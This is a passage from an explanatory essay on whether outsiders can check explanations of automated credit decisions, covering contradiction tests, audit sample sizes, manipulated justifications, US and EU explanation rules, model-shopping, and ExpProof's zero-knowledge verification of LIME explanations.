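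This guarantee covers only reasons that work as general rules. "We refuse everyone who earns less than £35,000" is such a rule, but "your income counted against you" is not, so no other applicant's case could contradict it. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that explanations are complete, but acknowledge that real ones may not be. They cite a study that found the explanations given by Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button incomplete and sometimes misleading.

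The pair is also guaranteed to exist only among *possible* applicants, and the bank may never have had two real customers who matched so closely. A group of customers is sure to contain the pair only if it includes every possible profile. That takes many more customers than there are profiles, because many customers will share a profile. If there are 1,000 equally common profiles, it would take about 7,500 customers on average to include them all. Five features with ten possible values each give 100,000 profiles, which would take about 1.2 million customers if they were equally common.

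The guarantee also does not cover discrimination by proxy. If a bank avoids lending to an ethnic minority by refusing applicants from certain postcodes, and openly gives postcodes as its reason, its explanations do not have to contradict each other.

Some contradictions also have innocent causes. The bank may have updated its model between the two decisions, or it may have used a legitimate feature that the applicants did not think to compare. Such features are easy to miss when a company holds a lot of data. According to research that Le Merrer and Trédan cite, Facebook used up to 893 features to choose advertisements.

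### How often a test finds a contradiction

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard it is to find an incoherent pair in the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict who was a bad credit risk, with about 77 per cent accuracy. They picked four features that a bank might want to hide, replaced one customer's values with another's, and checked whether the prediction changed.

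The last column of the table gives the number of pairs an auditor would have to test for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one contradiction, if every test has the same chance of success:

pairs needed = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − chance per pair)

| Features replaced | Predictions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | about 1,700 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 330 |
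| Employment | 1.86% | about 250 |
| Being a foreign worker | 2.27% | about 200 |
| All four | 4.25% | about 110 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence, not the 99 per cent they state. The networks also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points around the average of 4.25 when all four features changed, so some would have been much harder to catch than the table suggests.

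In another test, they gave one of the four features a random value instead of a real customer's. This changed 8.09 per cent of predictions but also produced some odd profiles, which a provider might recognise as artificial. A provider could also limit how many queries each user can make.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little practical chance of exposing a false explanation. But the networks they tested were ordinary models that had sex and age among their inputs and weren't built to discriminate. The low rates partly reflect how little those inputs mattered. Replacing a customer's sex and marital status changed about one prediction in 370.

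Contradictions are easier to find when the discrimination is worse. Suppose a bank would approve 60 per cent of a group of applicants if it recorded them all as men, but only 40 per cent if it recorded them all as women, and that being recorded as a man never costs anyone a loan. Then

chance of a contradiction = approval rate as men − approval rate as women = 20 per cent

An auditor would need only 21 pairs for a 99 per cent chance of finding a contradiction. If being recorded as a man sometimes hurt an applicant, contradictions would be even more common.

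The 20 points in this example differ from the parity gap, because a gap that came entirely from income would produce no such contradictions.

### Rules that cover a region

A pair of contradictory explanations refutes a rule that is meant to have no exceptions. Many explanations are meant to be only roughly right for people similar to the applicant, so one exception doesn't refute them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases an auditor needs to check such explanations.

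They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, produces such explanations directly. A bank using Anchors might say that it refuses nearly everyone who earns between £25,000 and £35,000 and has been in their job for less than two years. LIME's explanations imply a similar region, since its formula is meant to hold for people close to the applicant.

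The local loss of such an explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. Its local mass is the share of the whole population that falls in the region. A bank could reduce the loss to zero by shrinking the region until it contained just the applicant, but the explanation would then reveal only the bank's decision about her.

The auditor in this setting has no query access and gets only a random sample of customers, with the decision and the explanation for each. She chooses a tolerance γ, such as 20 per cent, and wants to know what share of the bank's explanations have a local loss above γ.

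A customer helps her check an explanation only if he falls in its region, so she needs more customers when the regions are smaller. Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation. Let ε₁ be the leeway she allows around γ, as a fraction of γ, let ε₂ be the margin of error on her final answer, and let ε be the larger of the two. For small margins, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that her sample n may be too small unless

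n > c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. Whatever method she uses with a smaller sample, there is some model and some set of explanations for which her answer will be wrong at least a third of the time. This is true even if every explanation is as simple as one from Anchors.

The auditor cannot get around this by combining weak clues from many regions. The proof constructs two situations that differ in their share of bad explanations but look exactly alike to her until she has seen many customers from the same region.

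They also prove that a simple procedure works if the sample is large enough. The auditor splits her customers into two groups and uses the second group to check the explanations given to the first. Leaving out logarithmic factors, she needs about

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

When the margins are small, both formulas grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so she needs about twice as many customers if the regions are half as large.

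*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports this result with a more general theorem about how many cases someone needs to estimate the average decision in every person's region. The number depends largely on how many people one can pick so that none of them falls in another's region. A small sample is enough if every region is the whole population, however complicated the model, but the sample has to be large if there are many small regions that don't overlap. Even someone who knows the model completely can need a large sample, because the average also depends on how common each type of applicant is.

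### How small the regions can get

To show how small λ can become, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg invent a population with d features, divided equally among three nested spheres. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one.

Now suppose that someone on the outer sphere gets a linear explanation, which draws a flat boundary between approvals and refusals. The spheres are curved and close together, so a flat boundary can separate them only within a small patch. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers very few people:

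local mass ≤ 3^(1 − d)

The table shows the largest share of customers that an accurate explanation can cover, and the average number of randomly chosen customers needed to find 30 in its region.

| Features | Largest share of the population covered | Customers needed to find 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 2,430 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 590,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | about 35 billion |

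With 20 features, checking one explanation would take more customers than there are people on Earth.

Thirty cases would give only a rough idea of whether one explanation is accurate, and the procedure from the proof requires many more. Suppose the auditor sets her tolerance at 20 per cent, accepts a leeway of half that in either direction, and wants an answer within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. She then needs about 520 customers in each region, or at least 42,000 in total even with only five features. A large bank has that many customers, but a campaign group would struggle to recruit them.

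The onion is an extreme case, because the decision depends on all the features together and reverses twice within a short distance. A credit model in which a higher income always helps and more debt always hurts might follow a simple rule over a much larger region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect tiny regions mainly for images and other data with many dimensions, and think Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features.

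The lower bound also does not apply to data in which exact profiles recur. If a table contains only categorical features, such as type of job and type of housing, a region can't be smaller than one profile, which many customers may share. Adding a single continuous feature, such as exact income, is enough to make the bound apply.

SHAP falls outside the theorem for a different reason. A SHAP explanation has no clear region and no rule for the people in it, so it isn't clear what an auditor should compare with other people's decisions. This does not make SHAP easier to audit, because a bank that tells an applicant her income lowered her score by 12 points has made no claim about other applicants that their cases could contradict.

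### Comparing people who get the same explanation

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures of how well a provider's explanations fit its decisions. Suppose a bank rejects a woman's application and says the reason is that she earns less than £35,000. The consistency of this explanation is the share of people given the same reason who got the same decision. Its sufficiency is the share of *all* applicants earning less than £35,000 who got the same decision, including those given a different reason or none.

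A bank can easily achieve consistency. If it gives the income reason only to people it has refused, the consistency is 1. SHAP explanations also automatically have a consistency of 1, because two people whose attributions add up to the same total have the same score and so get the same decision. This holds even if the bank has secretly moved points from postcode to income.

Sufficiency is harder to fake. If the bank accepted 30 of the 100 applicants who earned less than £35,000, the sufficiency is only 0.7, whatever the bank told them. But the figure depends on who applies. The same explanation's sufficiency could be high in a poor town and low in a rich one, so an auditor has to measure it again for each population.

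Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that checking becomes impossible if no two people get the same explanation. A bank's customers can learn less from comparing their letters when the letters are more personalised.

### True statements in defence of a racist model

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) tested what these comparisons would reveal about a provider acting in bad faith. It used the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, keeping 1,235 of them as test cases. Four systems classified each defendant as high or low risk: COMPAS itself, one that was always right about who would reoffend, one that guessed at random, and one that ranked defendants entirely by race.

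The provider had to justify each classification with a simple statement that anyone could verify in public records. The statement could mention up to two features, but not race, sex or age. For example, it could say that people with the same charge and the same number of earlier convictions had reoffended significantly more often than defendants in general. Past records contain so many patterns that the provider could usually find a true statement to support a decision it had already made.

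For 68 per cent of the defendants, the records supported a justification for *either* classification. The provider could justify 88 per cent of the racist system's decisions, compared with 91 per cent of COMPAS's and 83 per cent of the random ones.

A defendant therefore learns almost nothing from receiving a verifiable justification. If we treat COMPAS as an example of an acceptable system, which many people would dispute, the likelihood ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.96. If the provider fails to find a justification, the ratio is about 1.4, which is still weak evidence of racism.

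These statements were verifiable, but they were not about the model. The provider said similar people had often reoffended and left the defendant to assume this was why the system had rated him a high risk.

Zhou and Joachims then imagined that everyone shared their decisions and justifications. Many of the justifications now conflicted with other people's decisions. The average sufficiency, when the provider stayed silent about decisions it couldn't justify, was:

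| System | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.67 |
| Always right | 0.66 |
| Racist | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.49 |

The racist system scored only slightly worse than COMPAS. Even the system that was always right had many conflicts, because no rule with only two features can match everyone's outcome. An auditor who measured 0.61 would not know whether the provider was hiding something or had merely kept its explanations short. Collecting more cases would make the 0.61 more precise, but she still would not know what an honest provider would have scored. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold that separates malice from simplification.

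The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly. The same self-serving provider justified the decisions of all four systems, so Zhou and Joachims compared good and bad decisions, not honest and dishonest explanations. Honest explanations of COMPAS might have scored well above 0.67, in which case a threshold could separate them from dishonest ones.

Another comparison was much more informative. Zhou and Joachims let auditors write their own justifications, with up to three features, and allowed them to mention race. Sufficiency rose from 0.62 to 0.92 for the racist system, but by less than 0.02 for the other three. The provider's official reasons explained the racist system's decisions poorly, and adding race made the explanation much better.

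As Zhou and Joachims point out, the auditors needed only the decisions and the facts of each case for this, not the official explanations. The racist system was also easy to catch because, like the systems in the Rule of Thumb tests, it used nothing but one forbidden feature. A subtler bias might be hard to tell apart from the slight rise the other systems showed.

### Who can use a contradiction

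An applicant on her own can rarely use contradictions, because she has only one letter and would have to know someone who matched her closely and got the opposite decision. A counterfactual is more useful to her because she may be able to test it by herself.

A group that pools its letters has a better chance, particularly if the letters state firm rules. One accepted customer who earns £30,000 refutes "we refuse everyone who earns less than £35,000", so the group doesn't need a representative sample. The group can then ask the bank to explain the difference between two named customers. The bank may have an innocent answer, such as a feature the customers hadn't compared, but it will have to commit to that answer, which the group can check against other members' cases.

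Pooling would, however, require members to tell each other about their savings, debts and employment, and they may not know everything the bank holds about them. If they find no contradiction, they have learned little, because the group may be too small. When the regions are small, a group of users cannot establish that the explanations are generally reliable, and in that sense Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg are right that groups are never in a position to audit them. But their own upper bound shows that a large enough group could do so when the regions are large, and a group can expose a false rule with far fewer cases than it needs to certify the honest ones.

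An auditor with query access can submit a matching application herself instead of waiting for a customer who fits. In the onion example with 20 features, she could create 30 cases inside the region instead of searching through 35 billion customers. She would still need data on real customers to know which cases in the region are common.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an outside auditor with more access to the model, although they expect companies to resist publishing their models. Le Merrer and Trédan hope that cryptographic proofs could establish trust instead. Even with full access, an auditor who finds no contradictions has not shown that the explanations are fair to the people who receive them. For example, Bob's letter to Alice would have passed every consistency check here because it was true.

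## How much freedom is left when a regulator fixes the method in advance?

Bob gave Alice true reasons, but he chose which ones to give. A regulator could take that choice away by deciding in advance how lenders must work out their reasons. If the rule were precise enough, two lenders with the same model would have to send the same applicant the same letter. A lender who sent a different letter would have broken the rule, even if everything in it was true.

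### What a rule can and cannot fix

To fix the method in advance, a regulator has to know every choice that can change an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies five in methods that divide a prediction among its features. Three are familiar from SHAP and LIME: what it means to leave a feature out, which reference data to use, and which altered cases count as close to the applicant. The other two are the path that a method such as Integrated Gradients follows from a reference case to the applicant, and the quantity that some methods pass backwards through the layers of a neural network.

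Sarpong and Commey think that how leaving a feature out is defined often matters most in SHAP. Suppose a model ignores income and gives 0 points to everyone in one district and 100 to everyone else. Half of all applicants live in the district and half have low incomes, but 80 per cent of the low earners live in the district. The average score is 50. A low earner in the district scores 0, so SHAP divides −50 points between her two features, district and income.

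| What SHAP puts in place of an omitted feature | District | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Values from random people | −50 | 0 |
| Values from people who share her remaining features | −35 | −15 |

In the second row, SHAP attributes part of her low score to income because income helps predict where someone lives. Given only her low income, the expected score is 20, which is 30 points below the average. Once her district is known, her income changes nothing. SHAP averages these two effects, −30 and 0, and attributes −15 to income. A bank that wanted to play down its use of districts would prefer this version, and a rule that required only the use of SHAP would let it choose.

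Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions they make. Reporting a choice lets an auditor repeat the calculation, but it does not stop anyone from choosing what suits them. A regulator could go further by requiring banks to complete a similar form before seeing any results.

Some of a bank's choices are much easier to fix than others.

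| Choice | What a regulator could require | What the bank could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One named method | Little, if the method suits the bank's type of model |
| Settings | A value for each setting | Anything the rule forgets to mention |
| Reference data | A defined group, such as last year's applicants | Whom to attract as applicants |
| Number of reasons | The four largest, for example | How finely to divide debt or income into separate features |
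| Random seed | A number that the regulator draws | Other details of the training |
| Features | A ban on some of them | Which of the others to use |
| Training data | A record of where they came from | Which customers and years to include |
| Model | A simple type, or a minimum accuracy | Which of many equally accurate models to use |

In Caraker and colleagues' credit example, the random seed determined which of two main reasons ranked first, with about even odds. A bank that tried seven seeds would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that gave the order it wanted. If the regulator drew the seed after the bank had handed over its data and training program, the bank would get only one try.

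The last three rows are harder to fix in advance, because a regulator who chose a bank's features, data and model would be running much of its lending business. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who deploys an opaque model will always keep some discretion. They conclude that a society that refused to allow any discretion would have to forbid such models and require ones that people can read or that it has constrained in some other way.

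### The American rule for scored refusals

American lenders have worked under a partial rule of this kind for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9* (as posted online in August 2026), lists two acceptable methods for selecting those reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system.

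Under both methods, the bank compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The pass-mark method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum needed for approval, while the all-applicants method uses the average for everyone who applied. The main reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average.

Here is an invented applicant who received 45 points in total:

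| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Debt | 15 | 28 | 13 | 30 | 15 |
| Length of credit record | 10 | 18 | 8 | 38 | 28 |
| Total | 45 | 76 | 31 | 113 | 68 |

The pass-mark method ranks debt as the applicant's main problem, while the all-applicants method ranks her short credit record first and debt last. The rankings differ because people who barely pass also tend to have short records, so hers is unusual only compared with those of applicants in general. If the bank gave two reasons, it could decide whether to mention debt by choosing the method.

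The CFPB does not require a particular number of reasons, though it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. A bank that uses three factors could list them all, but if it uses 40, the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant is told about.

The two methods are closely related to SHAP. If a score is a plain sum of points, and SHAP replaces an omitted feature with values from random people in the reference data, then

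φ for a factor = applicant's points − average points in the reference data

Her SHAP values are therefore the negatives of the shortfalls in the table. In effect, the CFPB has fixed the formula but lets the bank choose between two sets of reference data.

The regulator has also left the limits of the rule vague. The commentary does not define "slightly above", and it lets a bank use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either named method. Suppose a bank counted everyone who passed by up to 25 points, and the averages in this wider group were 35 for payment history, 28 for debt and 24 for length of record. The applicant's shortfalls would be 15, 13 and 14, and payment history would come first. Each of the three factors can therefore become the main reason under some version of the calculation. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether the wider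 group is still acceptable.

The bank also decides what counts as one factor. If it scored card debt and other loans separately, her shortfall of 13 under the pass-mark method might split into 7 and 6. Payment history would then come first and the two kinds of debt last, even though her total and the decision stayed the same. An auditor who has the points can undo this by adding related factors together, and a regulator could require the bank to do the same before ranking them.

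### What the rule does exclude

Even so, the bank has lost a good deal of freedom. It can't name a factor it did not score. If it also scored income, and the applicant received more points for it than every group's average, none of these comparisons could make income a reason for the refusal.

The prescribed reference data also block an evasion that a bank could use if it chose the data itself. If a model unlawfully deducts 20 points from women, and women make up half of the reference data, the average deduction is 10 points. A woman's shortfall on this factor is then 10 points, as large as the one for payment history under the pass-mark method. If the bank could compare her only with other women, her shortfall would be zero.

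According to the CFPB, a bank must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for a refusal, even one whose connection with repayment would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. Under this rule, Bob would have had to disclose Alice's sex if his model scored it and it was a principal reason for refusing her, but not if he had scored career breaks instead.

But the bank commits itself to very little in the notice. The CFPB does not make lenders explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the bank can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She gets no figure that she could test by applying again. She also can't learn from the main reason what would have got her the loan. If the pass mark was 75, she would still have failed with her debt score raised to the pass-mark group's average, which would have given her 58 points, or with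 her length of record raised to the average of all applicants, which would have given her 73.

An auditor also cannot recalculate the reasons for an employee's judgement. Some banks score an application and then have an employee review it. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score fell in a middle band that required a review. For the employee's decision, they must be factors that he actually considered. A bank that sent more applications to its staff could therefore avoid much of the recalculation, although it would have to pay for the reviews.

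Lenders that buy a credit score from someone else must still give specific reasons for their own decisions. Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose a credit score they used and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of recent enquiries is among them. The CFPB says this list does not replace those reasons.

The CFPB's methods work best for scorecards, where each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on income, so debt has no separate score that a bank could compare with an average. The bank then needs something like SHAP, and has to decide again what it means to leave a feature out. It could argue that its results are substantially similar to those the CFPB's methods would have produced, but nobody can calculate those results for such a network.

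### European law sets an aim and leaves the method open

In case C-203/22, the dispute about the €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the applicant can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her only the algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

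That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not specify which data the company should vary. Under the either-or rule about income and address, the bank could follow the suggestion by mentioning only income or only the district. The duty to explain which data the company used is more demanding. If courts apply it strictly, the bank would have to mention both, and Bob's letter would fall short because it concealed that his model used Alice's sex.

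The judgment also limits what a company can keep secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. This matters for manipulated explanations because someone other than the bank can see the material behind the letter. But the authority receives that material to weigh secrecy against access, and it would need time and technical skill to check whether the letter was accurate. Proceedings can also be slow; the Vienna court decided to refer its questions in February 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), and waited three years for the answer.

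Under a directive that has applied since 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing, and for a person to review it, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The older right under the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice read that condition broadly in 2023, ruling that an agency's score can count as the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Because the directive requires only that automated processing be involved, a European bank could not avoid explaining its model just by having an employee sign off on the result.

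The EU's AI Act adds a third right. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms.

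It is hard to say whether a refused applicant can already use Article 86. Formally, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

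However, the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 would not apply to any of them before then. Even after that date, the amended Act covers high-risk systems that were already in use only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A private bank that kept its old model might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under the GDPR and the credit directive.

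None of these three rights requires a bank to use SHAP, a particular counterfactual search or any other specific method. Technical standards could eventually supply some of the detail, but they are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

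### Searching among models

Even if a regulator fixes the method, its settings and the reference data, an unfair bank can still choose, from many equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient explanations. This is called x-hacking.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this freedom is worth. Before the rule, the bank could choose among 3 methods, 5 settings, 10 sets of reference data and 20 equally accurate models, which makes 3,000 combinations. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of hiding the factor that worries the bank, then

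chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99^(number of combinations)

With 3,000 combinations to choose from, the bank is practically certain to succeed, but its chance falls to 18 per cent when the rule limits it to the 20 models.

This would make a harmless explanation much better evidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 providers, if only 18 per cent of the unfair ones could produce a harmless explanation, receiving one would lower the probability that a provider is unfair from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. Before the rule, it would not have lowered that probability.

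But models for tables of customer data often take little computation to train. A bank that trained 300 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a convenient one, and the auditor would again learn nothing from a harmless explanation. In reality the combinations are not independent, because similar models tend to have similar explanations, so the search would be less productive both before and after the rule. Even so, a rule about explanations needs some limit on the search for models. The regulator could require the bank to register its training plan in advance, or to report every model it trained and the reason for its final choice. Either requirement would help only if the bank could prove that it had complied.

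### Is a known method too easy to beat?

When the method is fixed in advance, a dishonest bank also knows exactly what it has to beat. Slack and colleagues designed their concealing systems specifically for SHAP and LIME, and the provider that could hide an entire parity gap from FRAUD-Detect knew the auditor's threshold. Publishing the reference data would also help a bank build one of the misleading models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof.

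A dishonest bank can already prepare for SHAP and LIME, because they are the obvious choices for an audit. Fixing the method in advance only assures the bank that it need not prepare for any others, so its advance knowledge is a weaker objection to fixed methods than it first seems. The rule also removes the bank's easiest option, which is to choose a favourable method without telling any lies.

A more basic worry is that the regulator may prescribe a poor method. For example, a law might require banks to use SHAP to tell applicants whether a raise would help them, a task at which Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP rarely beat guessing. Honest banks would then have to send misleading letters, and applicants might trust the letters more because the government had approved the method. A bad rule could also stay in force for years after researchers had found its flaws.

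How serious this is depends on what people use the letter for. The pass-mark method is bad at telling our applicant what would get her the loan, as we saw with the 58 points. For a scorecard, though, it accurately shows where she fell short of people who barely passed, and an auditor can check it by subtraction. With a more complicated model, a prescribed counterfactual would often be the safer choice, because an auditor can check whether it is true with a single query. The regulator would have to specify which features the bank must vary, since otherwise the bank could write about income every time.

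### Letting the auditor choose

A regulator could make preparation harder by letting the auditor choose the method after the bank has committed itself to a model. Suppose there are five suitable methods and the bank can hide its discrimination from two of them. If the auditor draws one at random, the bank escapes 40 per cent of the time. If she draws two, it escapes only when she happens to pick the two it has prepared for:

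2/5 × 1/4 = 10 per cent

Chauhan and colleagues' success with combinations of SHAP and LIME gives this some support. But the calculation assumes that the five methods fail in different ways. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail in the same way, so drawing both would add less than the calculation suggests.

The auditor's freedom must also be limited. Suppose a fair bank's explanations have a 5 per cent chance of looking damaging by accident under any one method. An auditor who tried 20 unrelated methods and reported only the worst result would have a 64 per cent chance of finding something that looked damaging. The auditor should therefore choose the method at random, record the choice before running anything, and report the result whatever it is.

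Choosing the explanation method at random suits audits better than letters to refused applicants. A bank has to send these letters every day, and if the method kept changing, two applicants could not tell whether their letters differed because of their circumstances or because of the random choice.

### Keeping the reference data secret

The auditor could also publish the method but keep the reference data to herself, so that the bank cannot shape its model around them. This protects less than it appears to if her data are a random sample of the bank's own applicants. Suppose that points for debt vary among applicants with a standard deviation of 15. The average in a secret sample of 1,000 people will then usually fall within one point of the average for all applicants:

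2 × 15 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.95

The bank already knows the average for all its applicants, so it can predict her results almost perfectly. Secrecy works better if the bank doesn't know which *group* she will use. In the worked example, switching from people just above the pass mark to all applicants reversed the order of the three factors, so a bank that had prepared for one comparison might be caught by the other.

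If the auditor keeps her reference data secret, nobody else can check her calculation. An applicant could not confirm a letter that relied on the data, and a bank could not defend itself against a mistaken accusation. The auditor could reduce the problem by releasing each set of reference data, with personal details protected, after replacing it with a new one.

### Changing the rule from time to time

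A regulator that revised its rules regularly could drop a method after researchers had shown how it fails. Revisions would have to be quicker than the EU's standards process, because a bank can retrain its model far faster than officials can agree on a text.

Changing the method would also give auditors a chance to catch models tuned to look harmless under the old one. If every bank had to explain its existing model with both methods, a tuned model might look quite different under the new one. Honest banks' explanations would change too, since the methods measure different things, so the auditor would have to compare each bank with others that use similar models. A bank whose explanations changed far more than theirs would need to account for the difference, though the cause might only be closely correlated features.

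For the comparison to work, each bank must keep its old model unchanged until both sets of explanations are finished. If a bank could retrain first, it would have time to prepare for the new method, and the auditor would see only the explanations the bank was ready to give.

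## Can a company prove that it followed the fixed method?

A rule about how to explain decisions is useful only if someone can tell whether the bank obeyed it. An auditor can check a scorecard's explanations by subtraction, but if the bank uses a confidential neural network, she may see only the letters. She couldn't tell from those letters if the bank had decided with one model and run LIME on a more innocuous one, swapped models after an audit, or rerun LIME with different random numbers until it liked the result.

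In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) respond directly to the 2022 critique with a system that lets a customer detect such cheating without seeing the model. The system uses two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

### Committing to a hidden model

To make a commitment, the bank feeds its model's weights, the numbers that determine its decisions, into a function that turns them into a short string, and publishes the string. In practice, nobody can find a second set of weights that gives the same string, so the bank cannot later pass off a different model as the original. The string does not reveal the weights, provided the bank also feeds a long, secret random number into the function. Without that number, outsiders could guess likely models and check whether their strings match the published one.

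A commitment alone is useful to a regulator who can demand the model. If she requires banks to explain their existing models with a new method, she can recompute the string and confirm that a bank did not retrain its model first. An applicant never gets the model, so she needs more than a commitment.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank can use one to show that the model it committed to, given the applicant's data, produces a refusal. The bank can always prove this if it is true, and has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof if it is false.

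Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how such proofs work. The bank's software rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications and encodes all the intermediate results in polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If any step is wrong, an equation between polynomials fails. The customer's software does not have to check every step, because two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points. If the highest power is a million and the software tests one random point out of 10⁷⁶, then

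chance that a false calculation passes ≤ 10⁶ ÷ 10⁷⁶ = 10⁻⁷⁰

The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* proposes public logs of commitments and proofs that would show that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy. ExpProof extends this idea to explanations.

### How ExpProof checks a letter

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes commitments to its model and to a secret random number. The type of model and LIME's settings are public.
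2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate the altered versions of her data that LIME needs. It then runs the model on each version, fits LIME's formula, and lists the features with the largest coefficients.
4. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out each of these steps correctly with the committed model.
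5. Her software checks the proof against the public commitments.

The two random numbers prevent the bank from choosing a convenient set of altered cases. The bank fixed its own number before it saw the auditor's, so it cannot control the sum. This protection would weaken if the bank could blame a technical fault and ask her for a new number whenever it disliked the result.

Fitting LIME's formula means finding the coefficients with the smallest error, including a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Proving every step of that search would be slow, so the bank proves only that its answer is good enough. It does this by solving a companion problem, the dual, whose value can never exceed the smallest possible error:

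bank's error − smallest possible error ≤ bank's error − dual value ≤ 0.001

If the bank's formula has an error of 0.1204 and the dual value is 0.1200, no other formula can beat it by more than 0.0004. The customer can be sure of this without knowing the best formula.

The tolerance of 0.001 still leaves the bank a little freedom. In the experiments, the altered cases varied by about 0.2 standard deviations in each feature. By a rough calculation, changing one coefficient by 0.2 adds ½ × 0.2² × 0.2² = 0.0008 to the error, so the bank could make this change and still pass. That might be enough to swap the order of two reasons of similar size. Yadav and colleagues say the tolerance should be public and, ideally, set by the customer or a regulator.

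### What the proofs cost

The team tested ExpProof on US census incomes, German Credit and the Taiwanese credit card data, using small neural networks and random forests of five or six trees. LIME used 300 altered cases and named five features. For neural networks with standard LIME, every version took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, and every proof was at most about 13 kilobytes.

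The table gives average resource use for standard LIME and for BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

| | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
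| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

The bank does nearly all of the work, whereas a customer who compares letters has to find other customers first. If each proof takes 1.5 minutes, a bank that refused 10,000 people a day would need 11 servers like the team's 64-processor machine. A large lender can afford that, and a delay of a few minutes doesn't matter for a refusal letter.

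Proofs take longer for larger models. When the team increased a network from 2 hidden layers to 40, the time needed to prove its decisions on the altered cases rose from 42 to 319 seconds. The other parts of the proof hardly changed.

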